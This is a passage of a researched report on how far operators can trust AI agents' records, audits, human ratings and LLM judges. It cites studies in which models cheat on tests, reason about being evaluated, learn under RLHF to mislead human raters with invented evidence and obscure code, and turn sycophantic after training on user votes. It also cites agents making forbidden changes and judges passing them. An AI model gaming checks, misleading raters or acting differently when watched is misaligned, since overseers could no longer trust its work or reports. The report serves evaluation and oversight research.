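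| *All 11 models* | *11.6%* | *7.5%* | *3.1%* | *0.4%* |

Neither fix worked for every model, and Mistral Large 4 hardly responded to either. Nakayashiki tested the fixes only on meaningless failures, so the study can't rule out that an agent told that nothing may need to change would also ignore a failure that shows a tool has broken.

Lessons from lucky successes did little harm. After the worse tool happened to succeed, the models chose it 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note. One possible reason is that, under ReasoningBank's failure instruction, the writer has to consider why the run failed and how to prevent that, which presupposes a fault in the method. The study didn't test this explanation, and it covers only a single lesson read once. The effect might be better or worse for an agent with hundreds of stored lessons.

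### Outcomes that never reach the record

When someone blocks an action, nobody finds out whether it would have worked. PolicyGuard's tests include a rare case where the answer is known. A customer wrote "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead", and the checking model rejected this because it wasn't the literal word "yes". The agent passed 1 of 4 attempts at the task with the checking model and all 4 without it. An airline using that model would have seen only a blocked action, and might have credited the model with preventing a mistake.

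A record of outcomes can also mislead when an airline lets an agent act alone only on cases that look safe. Suppose an agent handles 60 cancellations with 90% confidence, and 54 succeed. It reports 40% confidence on another 40, which go to staff. The record shows a 90% success rate, but if the 40% confidence was accurate, the agent would have succeeded on only 70% of all 100 cancellations. A manager who sees only the 90% might decide that the agent is ready to handle every cancellation alone.

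If the manager instead trusts the agent too little on group bookings and stops using it for them, the manager gets no new results that could show the agent is more reliable than they thought. Lee and See described this problem in industrial automation.

A cautious agent can leave similar gaps. *PROBE* (2026) had an auditing model pose as a customer to test whether a travel agent followed its policies. The agent often searched for flights but rarely booked, changed or cancelled anything. Several policies apply only at those later steps, so the audit found few violations there but also little evidence that the safeguards worked.

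Random audits can fill these gaps. The airline picks some of the 40 referred cancellations at random, say 10, and has the agent write out what it would have done while an employee handles the real booking. An expert then marks the agent's version. Each audited case represents four referred ones, so if the agent gets 4 of the 10 right, the estimate for all 100 cancellations is 54 + 4 × 4 = 70 successes. That estimate could easily be ten too high or too low, but the method is right on average.

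The operator has to select cases for audit at random. If staff choose them, they will tend to pick the suspicious ones, and the agent will look worse than it is. The chances of selection can be unequal. For example, the operator can audit half of the expensive cancellations and a tenth of the cheap ones, as long as each audited case is weighted by the inverse of its chance of selection. Auditing a random share of recorded successes also helps the operator find the false passes described above.

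METR's maintainer review had a smaller gap of this kind. The maintainers mostly reviewed patches that had passed the tests, and METR assumed they would have rejected those that failed. To check, METR gave them 31 failed patches covering 27 tasks and found that the tests had wrongly rejected valid work on one task. With so few tasks, the true share could be as high as about 19%, so the check supports the assumption only loosely.

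### Failures that appear later

Some outcomes are right when someone checks them and wrong a week later. *Global Coherence* (2026) built this into simulated telecoms support tasks, in which an agent makes a valid change to a customer's account and the system later silently undoes it. A check at the time of the change would have recorded a success. One setup the paper tested includes a monitor that notifies the agent if a completed change no longer holds.

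Failures discovered late are especially misleading when an operator compares versions. Suppose 10% of an airline agent's cancellations go wrong. Half of these failures are obvious the same day, and passengers discover the rest over the next two months when they notice missing refunds. The old version's record would show a failure rate close to 10%. A new version launched two weeks ago would show between 5% and 6%, even if it were no better, because most of its less obvious failures wouldn't have been discovered yet.

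The airline can avoid this by giving both versions' failures the same amount of time to appear, for example by counting only those found within seven days of each cancellation. That comparison is fair unless one version's failures take longer to appear, but it understates both failure rates. To measure the full rate, the airline has to check a random sample of cancellations after the two months have passed.

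### How much do 300 successes prove?

An agent that has handled 300 cancellations without a failure may still fail about once in 100. If its true failure rate is *f* and results are independent, the chance of 300 successes in a row is (1 − *f*)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01.

For *n* successes and no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It applies to any outcome that hasn't occurred yet, including success. METR found no mergeable patches among 15, which is compatible with a true rate of mergeable patches of up to 18%. The three models in Nakayashiki's study that never chose the worse tool in about 250 scenarios could still choose it up to 1.2% of the time.

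Whether a 1% failure rate is good enough depends on how much a failure costs. By the earlier rule, an agent that saves $10 per cancellation and fails 1% of the time can act alone only where a failure would cost less than $990. If a failure could cost $10,000, a cautious operator would need to see about 3,000 successes in a row before letting the agent act alone. A single failure also weakens the case considerably. One failure in 300 gives an upper bound of about 1.6% on the failure rate.

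The 300 results may also be much weaker evidence than they appear. Suppose they come from ten fare types, with 30 cancellations each, and the agent handles either all cancellations of a given fare type correctly or none of them. The airline then has only ten observations about fare types. Even if those ten were chosen at random from a longer list, the upper bound on the share of fare types the agent mishandles is 26%.

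The bound holds only if the tests represent the work. In *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), a coding agent built a customer-service agent for a shop and tested it on ten scenarios of its own, all of which passed. Ten successes on randomly chosen tasks would have put the failure rate below 26% with 95% confidence. But the shop agent failed about 40% of the time on the benchmark's tasks, on parts of the policy that the ten scenarios didn't cover.

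### When the agent or its work changes

A record covers one version of an agent on the tasks it was given at the time. The pass rate of the best models on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so an eight-month-old record can be almost useless for estimating what a current model can do. Providers don't always announce when they change a model. Nakayashiki notes that models served over the internet change, and limits his results to the versions that providers were running on one day.

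A new version can also make an old check less reliable. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than earlier models on METR's tasks, so a test suite that was accurate for those models might pass more of Sol's failures. An operator who upgrades should restart the count and audit the check again.

Changes in the mix of tasks are easier to correct for if the record lists the kind of task. Suppose an agent correctly handles 90% of cancellations for single bookings and 33% for group bookings. When group bookings make up 10% of cancellations, it succeeds 84% of the time. If they rise to 40% in the holiday season, its success rate drops to 67%, although the agent hasn't changed. The manager can predict this drop by weighting the two recorded rates by the new proportions.

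That calculation only works for the kinds of cases already in the record. Suppose an agent skips the booking-time check on 12% of cancellations, but every passenger so far has been honest, so the record shows no failures from this. If one passenger in five starts giving a false date to get a refund, about 2.4% of cancellations will break the policy, and the airline could not have foreseen this from past outcomes. Rabinovich and colleagues give a similar example of a clinic that charges Gold members less. As long as no customer lies, an agent that believes anyone who claims to be a Gold member looks perfectly reliable.

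Benchmark records can also mislead because the model may have seen the tasks before. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning included the parameter and roughly which version of Django had introduced it. Memorized details like these won't help the model with an airline's private code.

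An agent might also behave differently when it recognises a test. METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. This doesn't prove that the model behaved better or worse as a result, but it makes test results a less certain guide to ordinary use. METR adds that it could become more worried if future models misbehave much less in such tests, because they may have learned to avoid detection. Random audits of live work reduce the problem because they sample the agent's behaviour under the conditions the operator cares about. They work best when the agent can't tell from the task which episodes someone will check.

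## How reliable are human ratings of an agent's work?

Random audits and even automatic records of outcomes depend on human judgement. An expert marks the agent's work in an audit, and engineers write the test suites. People judge well when they can see the result and have time to check it, but many of the ratings that operators collect come from people who can't see the result and don't have time to check it.

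### What each rater can see

The passenger asked for a refund to her card and got a travel voucher. An expert who reviews the episode afterwards can open the booking and payment records, compare them with the fare rules and find the voucher. A paid annotator usually reads the transcript and fills in a rubric, a list of criteria such as "the agent confirmed the refund method". If neither the transcript nor the rubric mentions the voucher, the annotator will miss it. The passenger can give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but she may do so before her card statement arrives. A clerk who approves the cancellation before it runs sees only what the agent proposes to do.

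| Kind of rating | What the rater sees | Cost | What it mostly measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review afterwards | The finished work and any records the expert looks up | Highest, especially without a time limit | Success |
| Paid annotation with a rubric | The transcript or output, and the criteria | Minutes of paid work per item | Whether the work meets the rubric |
| User vote | The reply, and whatever the user has noticed so far | Almost nothing | Satisfaction |
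| Approval before an action | The proposed action, but not its result | An interruption | Permission |

Careful rating is slow. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 20 graduate-level researchers compared pairs of AI answers. They took 7.3 minutes per pair when the answers came from models of very different ability, and 10.4 minutes when the same model had written both. At the slower pace, 1,000 judgements would take about 173 hours. An operator can collect thousands of user votes for free, but the users who vote may have had unusually good or bad experiences.

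### How often do raters agree?

Feng and colleagues cite two well-known datasets in which people compared AI answers. Raters agreed 66% of the time in AlpacaFarm and 63% in MT-Bench. If raters must choose one of two answers and choose each equally often, they would agree half the time by chance, so 66% agreement gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.32. If they can also call a tie, chance agreement may be as low as a third, and 63% agreement would then give a kappa of about 0.45.

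Ratings can also change with the order in which people see the answers. When Feng and colleagues swapped the two answers, human verdicts on the harder questions changed for about a third of pairs.

These figures are for single answers. Raters might agree more about an agent's episode, because some outcomes are easy to check, such as whether a refund reached the card. They might also agree less, because they may have to follow dozens of steps. Code review is closer to agent work, and it isn't very consistent either. Maintainers in METR's study rejected some patches that their own projects had already merged.

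Raters can also agree with each other and be wrong. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked computer science and electronic engineering students to decide whether AI-written programs were correct. The students could run the programs and write their own tests. Their ratings correlated at 0.63 with each other but only 0.49 with the results of the full test suite. (This correlation equals kappa when ratings are yes-or-no and raters pass equal shares of the work.) A likely reason is that the students took the same shortcut. They wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, while the full suites averaged 34.

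Kappa depends on how often the agent succeeds, as well as on the raters. Suppose two raters agree on 92 of 100 episodes. If each passes 50 episodes, kappa is 0.84. If each passes 95, they would agree on 90.5% by chance, and kappa is only 0.16. A low kappa for a very reliable agent may be poor evidence of how careful the raters were, so an operator should also look at the raw agreement and the pass rates.

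Raters agree more when they have worked out the definitions together. In Pochampally and colleagues' study, two researchers sorted students' comments about the OpenClaw agent into categories. They first labelled five participants' comments separately, then met to settle their differences and rewrite the categories. Their final agreement was 91%, with a kappa of 0.84. They didn't judge whether episodes had succeeded, but annotators who do could prepare in the same way.

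### Careless raters or an unclear task?

Suppose the passenger's ticket was non-refundable, so the airline's policy allowed only a voucher. One rater passes the episode because the agent followed the policy. Another fails it because the agent never told the passenger that she wouldn't get her money back. Both read the transcript carefully, but they disagree because nobody told them whether the agent had to explain the policy to succeed.

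This kind of disagreement may be common. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites research in which people's preferences diverged on more than 30% of examples because of systematic factors rather than random noise. Adding raters corrects only random errors. For example, if three raters each make independent mistakes on 20% of episodes, their majority verdict is right about 90% of the time. Even a hundred raters would not resolve a disagreement caused by unclear instructions, though they would measure the split more precisely.

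An operator can find out why raters disagree by giving them some of the same episodes again a few weeks later. If each rater repeats the earlier verdict and they still disagree with one another, the definition of success probably needs revising. If individual raters change their verdicts, they were either careless or looking at close calls.

A written explanation is weak evidence that an annotator judged carefully. Wu asked 50 paid annotators to choose the better of two AI answers and then explain their choice. In 200 cases, the explanation page secretly presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Annotators noticed only 9% of these swaps. When they didn't notice, their explanations were about as long as those for their real choices and took about as long to write. One annotator, who had compared two answers about why people call Lucifer the "morning star", praised the rejected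 answer as specific and accurate, although it contained factual errors.

Missed swaps suggest that people can defend a verdict they never gave. An operator who wants to know whether annotators checked an episode should therefore ask what they checked, such as which payment record they opened. A missed swap doesn't prove that the first choice was careless, because the page no longer showed the two answers side by side and some explanations still matched the original choice.

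Developers can also miss bad labels in routine checks. Reward models are trained on labels to predict which answer people will prefer. When Wu swapped 10% of the labels at random, the models' accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, which a developer could easily overlook.

### Training on human approval

Human ratings become less reliable when developers train a model to score well on them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a reward model fitted to people's ratings. If raters tend to miss a certain kind of error, training can teach the model to make that error.

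Wen and colleagues tested this in 2024 with small models on two tasks. In the first, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and 35 people hired online had three minutes to judge the answer. In the second, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program the model wrote. The raters earned more for correct judgements. After training, the models were barely more accurate, but raters approved their work more often. The table shows how often people approved wrong work, counting only the items the model got wrong both before and after training.

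| Task | Source of the reward | False-pass rate before | False-pass rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions | Reward model trained on ratings for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions | Reward model trained on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained question-answering models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. For the programming task, Wen and colleagues chose a reward that imitated the students' habit of writing a few simple tests. After training, wrong programs could pass every test a student wrote, and they were harder to read, with fewer functions and more complicated logic. The students spent slightly longer on these programs and still made more mistakes.

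*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later paper by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, casts doubt on how much of this would happen in ordinary training. They inspected the code and found that the reward models never received the passage, so they could reward only answers that sounded right. The model in training received a shortened passage, which in 86–88% of cases left out information needed to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full passage and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the gap between reward and accuracy disappeared.

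They tested only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human ratings. For programming, they found that the setup cut off about a third of the task descriptions, but they didn't rerun the experiment. So the size of the increases in the table is in doubt. The figures from before training are less affected, and even then, people with three minutes to judge an answer accepted more than 40% of the wrong ones as correct.

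### How user votes helped make GPT-4o sycophantic

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback can reward misleading people, and say this has happened in products trained on users' feedback. OpenAI has said that users' votes helped make one of its models more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to please users at the expense of honest or sensible advice. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

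OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI considered the votes useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable replies. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment and didn't measure how much of the sycophancy came from the votes alone.

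User feedback also influenced the decision to release the update. The small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and the standard tests looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The company released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

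By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, and block releases over behaviour problems even when user trials looked good.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should catch problems that users discover later, but a passenger who never notices that her refund is missing may remain satisfied for years.

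### Why approval is weak evidence of success

Users also give feedback when they approve an agent's action, let the agent run without asking, or stop it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked these choices in Claude Code, its coding agent, which at the time asked for approval of each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common with experience. People with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, and experienced users did so in about 9%.

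Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop checking every action and instead watch for problems. The Decoder, a technology news site, was more cautious and wrote that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Some of the change could also come from people who distrust the agent giving up early, which would make the remaining users look more trusting even if nobody had changed their mind.

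Neither trend shows how often the agent succeeded. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for interruptions. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). In another 7%, the user had received enough help to continue alone, which is closer to a success than a failure. In 5%, the user had changed the requirements.

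An explicit approval isn't much more reliable. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic published these results to support replacing approval requests with its own automatic check, and the testers weren't risking their own code. Even so, the decline during sessions fits the idea that approval becomes a habit.

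Suppose an airline's clerk behaves similarly, approving 97% of correct cancellations and 86% of wrong ones. If the agent proposes 80 correct cancellations and 20 wrong ones, the clerk approves about 78 of the correct ones and 17 of the wrong ones. About 82% of approved cancellations are therefore correct, barely more than the 80% expected without the clerk. An operator who counted every approval as a success would calculate a 95% success rate for the agent. Rejections are more informative, since only 46% of the rejected cancellations would have been correct.

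Closer attention wouldn't entirely solve the problem, because the clerk approves the action before it happens. A payment system can still reject a refund that the clerk was right to approve. The record should therefore store approval as permission and leave the outcome blank until someone checks it.

### What people can judge that automatic checks can't

People are more critical when they judge what the agent should be trying to do. Claude Code users reject only 3% of its requests to take a single action, but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Some of the rejected plans would presumably have worked but weren't what the user wanted. A test suite can't detect this unless someone has written tests for what the user wants.

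Users also notice problems that nobody thought to put in a rubric. In the study by Pochampally and colleagues, students asked an agent to plan a two-day schedule. They rated its success 4.30 out of 5 on average, but 8 of the 20 were surprised that the agent had saved a file in their folder without telling them. Some also worried that it had read financial documents unrelated to their request. A rubric that scored only the schedule would have missed both complaints. In the email task, one student told the agent to send the message but still expected a chance to review it first.

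OpenAI's expert testers gave a similar warning about GPT-4o when the measurements looked good. Their impressions were too vague to calculate a failure rate from, but they gave OpenAI a reason to look for a problem that no existing test covered.

People also supply the answers that researchers use to measure human error. In Wen and colleagues' study, groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the correct answers for the reading task, and people with no time limit also wrote the programming tests. An operator could similarly have experts spend an hour agreeing on what counts as a successful cancellation, including what the passenger must be told, before anyone rates a thousand cancellations.

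## How well do LLM judges match people and recorded outcomes?

Because few operators can pay experts to review every cancellation, many have a language model grade the episodes instead. In some tests, these LLM judges agreed with people about as often as chance would predict, and in others they agreed nearly as often as a second person did. They do best when they are given the right answer and the evidence is easy to find, and worst when they have to work out that a polite, orderly episode broke a rule.

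### Setting up a judge

An operator who sets up a judge has to choose what it reads. Take the passenger who asked for a refund to her card and got a travel voucher. A judge that reads only her request and the agent's final reply might see "Your flight is cancelled and your refund has been processed" and find nothing wrong. The full transcript would also include the tool call that issued the voucher. The airline's policy would let the judge check whether the fare allowed a refund, and the final state of the database would show what the passenger received.

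The operator also chooses the standard and the form of the verdict. The standard can be one broad question or a rubric, and the verdict can be a pass or fail, a score, or a choice between two attempts. The operator can add passes and fails directly to the record behind a trust estimate. A score needs a cut-off first, and raising the cut-off rejects more failures but also more successes. A choice between two attempts helps compare versions of an agent, but it can't give a success rate, because both attempts may have failed.

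Long transcripts are expensive to process, so some systems shorten them, which can remove evidence the judge needs. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes a model that had to approve an agent's changes to customers' orders before they went through. It received at most the last 20 messages, each cut to 800 characters. In one retail episode, the order's status began at character 950 of a tool result, so the model couldn't confirm that the order was still pending. It rejected a legitimate change five times, and the system blocked the change. In another episode, the shortened transcript no longer included the messages in which the customer proved her identity, so the model rejected her requests for lack of authentication.

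Safeguards built on this model didn't significantly reduce forbidden changes. Im traced the problem in these two episodes but didn't measure how much of the overall result it explains.

### Flagging faults it can't see

A judge can appear to detect faults that are missing from its input. Mohammadi (2026) showed this in *trajectory-judge* with a simulated customer-support desk. A scripted agent follows the correct procedure: it verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the policy, checks eligibility, issues a refund or refers the case to a person, and replies. A program then makes one change, such as skipping the eligibility check, and replays the run. Every faulty run has a matching clean run, and nobody has to label anything by hand. The test set contained 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six faults.

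Four of the six faults leave the final reply unchanged, so a judge that reads only the request and the reply gets the same input with or without the fault and can't tell the two runs apart. Yet a judge running on Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, flagged 34% to 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the fault. This share is the judge's recall, or one minus its false-pass rate.

The judge tended to flag certain kinds of reply, whether or not the run was faulty. It flagged 13 of the 17 clean runs that ended in a full refund, but none of the 50 clean runs in which the agent correctly referred an expired, non-refundable or wrongly claimed order to a person. This made faults that the program could insert only into refunds seem the easiest to detect.

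Mohammadi measures real detection by paired discrimination, the share of faulty runs that the judge flags minus the share of their clean twins that it flags. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that flags both equally often scores 0. For the four faults that don't affect the reply, paired discrimination was 0. Across all six faults, the judge's recall was 61%, but its paired discrimination was 0.16. When Mohammadi reran the same prompt on a newer version of the software that runs the model, recall on those four faults fell to 20–26%, and paired discrimination was still 0.

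The same model did far better when it could read every step and had instructions to check each one. It flagged all 200 of the hidden faults and none of the 100 clean runs. Further tests separated the effect of the extra information from that of the instructions:

| What the judge read | What it had to check | Paired discrimination on hidden faults |
|---|---|---|
| Request and reply | The reply | 0 |
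| Request and reply | Each step | About 0 |
| Every step | The reply | 0.69 |
| Every step | Each step | 1.00 |

When the judge could see every step but was told to check only the reply, it still caught every refund the agent had made without the eligibility check or for the wrong amount. It caught only 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent looked up the order a second time instead of reading the policy.

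Even with no false alarms in 100 clean runs, the judge's true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. Mohammadi calculates that at that rate, if 5% of real runs were faulty, only 55% of the judge's flags would be correct.

Reading every step also didn't make the judge check the reply properly. One of the remaining faults added an invented promise to the end of the reply, and the step-checking judge caught only 9 of 50 such cases. Eight of those nine contained the same sentence about a voucher. The judge passed, with 92% confidence, a reply that claimed to have cancelled a subscription, although no subscription appeared in the record. A majority vote over three readings tripled the time without a measurable benefit, because the judge usually missed the same promise in all three.

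A judge can also get high recall by flagging nearly every run. One judge running on an even smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged 397 of the 400 runs, which gave it 99% recall but no paired discrimination.

LLM judges may catch faults that a program inserts more easily than an agent's own mistakes. When Mohammadi had Qwen2.5-14B do the support work itself, automatic checks found faults in 13 of 60 episodes, and in all 13 the agent had stopped too early. The step-checking judge flagged only 6 of these, although it had caught 44 of the 50 early stops that the program inserted. Most of the 7 it missed ended with a reply that sounded as if the problem had been solved.

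### When an orderly transcript has the wrong outcome

Im tested judges on episodes in which agents made their own mistakes. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini agents attempted 50 airline and 40 retail tasks from τ²-bench, for a total of 2,160 episodes. The benchmark's state check compared the final database and the agent's required actions with an answer key. A GPT-4.1-mini judge read the transcript, sometimes shortened, without seeing the answer key or the company's policy, and judged each episode twice.

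The judge gave the same verdict both times on 98.2% of episodes, but it matched the state check on only 56.2%. It passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that the state check failed, and failed 17 of the 1,153 that the state check passed. A judge that passed everything would have matched the state check 53.4% of the time. Cohen's kappa, calculated from these counts, is about 0.07, which means the judge agreed with the state check only slightly more often than expected by chance.

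The state check might have been wrong, so Im and a colleague independently labelled 120 of the episodes without seeing any automatic verdict. They judged whether the agent had handled the request correctly, followed the policy, and been right to change the database or leave it alone. Their kappa was 0.69 for handling the request, 0.48 for the database decision, and only 0.31 for following the policy, even after they had met to clarify that criterion. They settled their remaining disagreements by discussing the evidence.

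The table compares several evaluators with the final human labels for whether the agent handled the request correctly. Im reports errors as shares of all episodes, and the last two columns convert these shares into true-pass and false-pass rates. The figures are weighted to represent all 2,160 episodes.

| Evaluator | Agreement with people | True-pass rate | False-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| State check | 82% | 80% | 16% |
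| GPT-4.1-mini judge | 58% | 97% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1-mini judge with the policy | 62% | 100% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol judge, full transcript | 74% | 77% | 30% |
| Passing everything | 57% | 100% | 100% |

Suppose an airline used a judge with the same error rates as GPT-4.1-mini on an agent that gets 70 of 100 cancellations right. The judge would pass about 68 of the 70 correct cancellations and 28 of the 30 incorrect ones, so the agent would seem to succeed 96% of the time. Only 71% of the cancellations that passed would be correct, about the same as the 70% without a judge.

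The most worrying failures were forbidden changes to the database, such as cancelling a reservation when the policy required the agent to refuse. Without safeguards, these occurred in 19.3% of airline episodes and 0.8% of retail episodes. The GPT-4.1-mini judge passed all 11 forbidden changes in the labelled sample. Im then gave several judges the complete transcripts. The table also shows how many of the 55 fully correct episodes each judge marked as failures.

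| Judge | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 | Correct episodes failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with the policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |

With only 11 cases, the exact rates are uncertain. Sol's 6 out of 11 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 23% to 83%.

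Giving Sol the policy made it stricter but worse at telling good episodes from bad ones. Without the policy, it passed 80% of the fully correct episodes and 36% of the 53 in which people judged the database decision wrong, a gap of 44 percentage points. With the policy, it passed 27% and 4%, a gap of about 23 points. An operator who tested Sol with the policy only on forbidden changes would have found no errors.

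### A simple rule that needs the answer

Im also tried a rule that doesn't use a language model. It checks whether the task called for a change to the database and whether the agent made one, and it passes the episode if the two match. The rule caught all 11 forbidden changes and failed only 2 of the 55 correct episodes. On whether the agent handled the request correctly, it matched people's judgments 77% of the time, and the difference from Sol without the policy was not statistically significant.

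The rule was certain to catch all 11 forbidden changes because of how Im defined them. An episode counted only if people judged the decision wrong and the agent had changed the database in a task that called for no change. The rule marks every episode that meets the second condition as a failure.

The rule also doesn't check what the agent changed. It passed 25 episodes in which the agent was right to change something but people thought the change itself or its timing was wrong. It would pass the passenger's voucher, because the request did call for a change.

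The rule also depends on knowing in advance whether each task calls for a change. The benchmark's answer key supplies this, but a deployed service usually has no such key. Im suggests that operators could specify the expected result for each type of request. That would work for fare enquiries, which should never change a booking, but not for cancellations in general, because the right response depends on the fare, the time of booking and other details.

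Automatic checks can also be too strict. Im describes an earlier comparison by Lù and colleagues, *AgentRewardBench* (2025), which tested 12 LLM judges and several benchmarks' rule-based checks on 1,302 episodes of agents using websites. Experts had labelled the episodes for success, side effects and repetition. The rule-based checks reported fewer successes than the experts did. Im's state check also marked as failures about 20% of the episodes that people considered successful. A judge that disagrees with an automatic check is therefore not necessarily wrong, although in Im's study people agreed with the check much more often than with the small judge.

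### Where judges come close to people

The best agreement comes from a benchmark that gives the judge the right answers. In *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), agents carried out incomplete requests on a simulated iPhone, such as "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow". The agent could find the usual restaurant in the user's history but had to ask about the time and the number of guests. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, read the agent's actions and screenshots along with the user's true preferences and intentions. It then marked each of the task's roughly five criteria as met or not met, and the agent succeeded only if it met them all.

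On 100 episodes, the judge, Sonnet 5, agreed with people on 95.7% of the criteria (kappa 0.89) and 97.0% of the verdicts on task success (kappa 0.94). The agents succeeded on between 26% and 48% of the tasks, so the judge couldn't have matched people this well by giving the same verdict every time. Only one person labelled each episode, so the study didn't measure how often two people would agree. Sonnet 5 was also one of the agents under test and could have favoured its own work, but a second judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, gave the same verdict on task success 96.4% of the time.

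In *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the LLM judge did better on some questions than on others. The benchmark splits 305 tasks on Linux computers into 2,814 subgoals that an agent has to complete in order. For each step, people recorded which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was possible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, then answered the same questions.

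The table gives macro-F1 scores out of 100. F1 for "yes" combines the share of a judge's "yes" answers that are right with the share of true "yes" cases it finds. Macro-F1 averages this with F1 for "no", so a judge can't score well by always giving the more common answer.

| Question about each step | Kappa between two people | Score for people | Score for the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is the agent working on? | 0.99 | 98.4 | 97.0 |
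| Did the step complete it? | 0.94 | 97.6 | 94.3 |
| Did the step make progress? | 0.87 | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Is the subgoal possible? | 0.85 | 91.6 | 61.9 |

Sol correctly judged whether the agent had completed a subgoal by the end of the task 94.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for people. It was much worse at recognising impossible subgoals, such as choosing a menu option that doesn't exist. Sol labelled only 5.1% of cases impossible, while people labelled 15.3%. A judge that called every subgoal possible would have scored about 46, so Sol's 61.9 shows only a little skill. Wang and colleagues suspect that these questions are more subjective, since an option that seems to be missing may be in another menu, though people still agreed on them fairly well.

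### High agreement when almost nothing goes wrong

Raw agreement can be misleading when violations are rare. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents did things nobody had asked for, such as installing unneeded software. Three people labelled 200 runs, and the majority label counted as correct. The table shows how well the best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, matched the majority labels.

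| Did the agent… | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| fail to read the required files, or read others? | 96.5% | 0.85 |
| fail to follow the instructions? | 72.0% | 0.37 |
| change its computing environment unnecessarily? | 92.5% | −0.01 |
| waste computing resources? | 93.5% | −0.02 |

Do and colleagues attribute the negative kappas largely to the rarity of violations. They also found that most disagreements involved very long logs, which may make it hard for the judge to track everything the agent did.

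Even allowing for how rare violations were, the judge did poorly on environment changes. Gemini's 92.5% agreement with people means they disagreed on 15 of the 200 runs. If they had agreed on even one violation, kappa would have been positive, so they agreed on none. Claude Sonnet 4.5, another judge in the study, disagreed with people on only four runs and also had a negative kappa, so by the same reasoning people flagged at most four runs. Gemini must therefore have flagged at least 11 runs that people considered acceptable.

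A judge that declared every run clean would have agreed with people at least 98% of the time, compared with 92.5% for Gemini. The sample contains too few real violations to show whether an LLM judge can find them. To find out, an operator would need to test the judge on episodes with many known failures.

### What makes an episode easy to judge?

Some of the difference between these studies comes from the judges. Im's main judge was a small model from 2025, while Ning and colleagues used a much newer one. But even the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, performed very differently across several of the studies. It was nearly as good as people at recognising completed subgoals in OSWorld-Pro, but agreed with people on only 74% of the customer-service episodes in Im's study. When King and colleagues had it estimate whether other agents had succeeded, it did little better than chance at ranking the successes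 above the failures. The measures differ, but the model's performance varies too much for one accuracy figure to apply to every job.

Judges seem to do best when they compare a record with a known answer. In iPrefBench, the judge had the correct restaurant and party size to check against. In SWE-Misbehavior, Gemini did best on the question that came with a list of the files the agent should have read. Im's judge had no known answer. Even with the policy, it had to find the relevant rules, apply them to the customer's booking and work out what the agent should have done.

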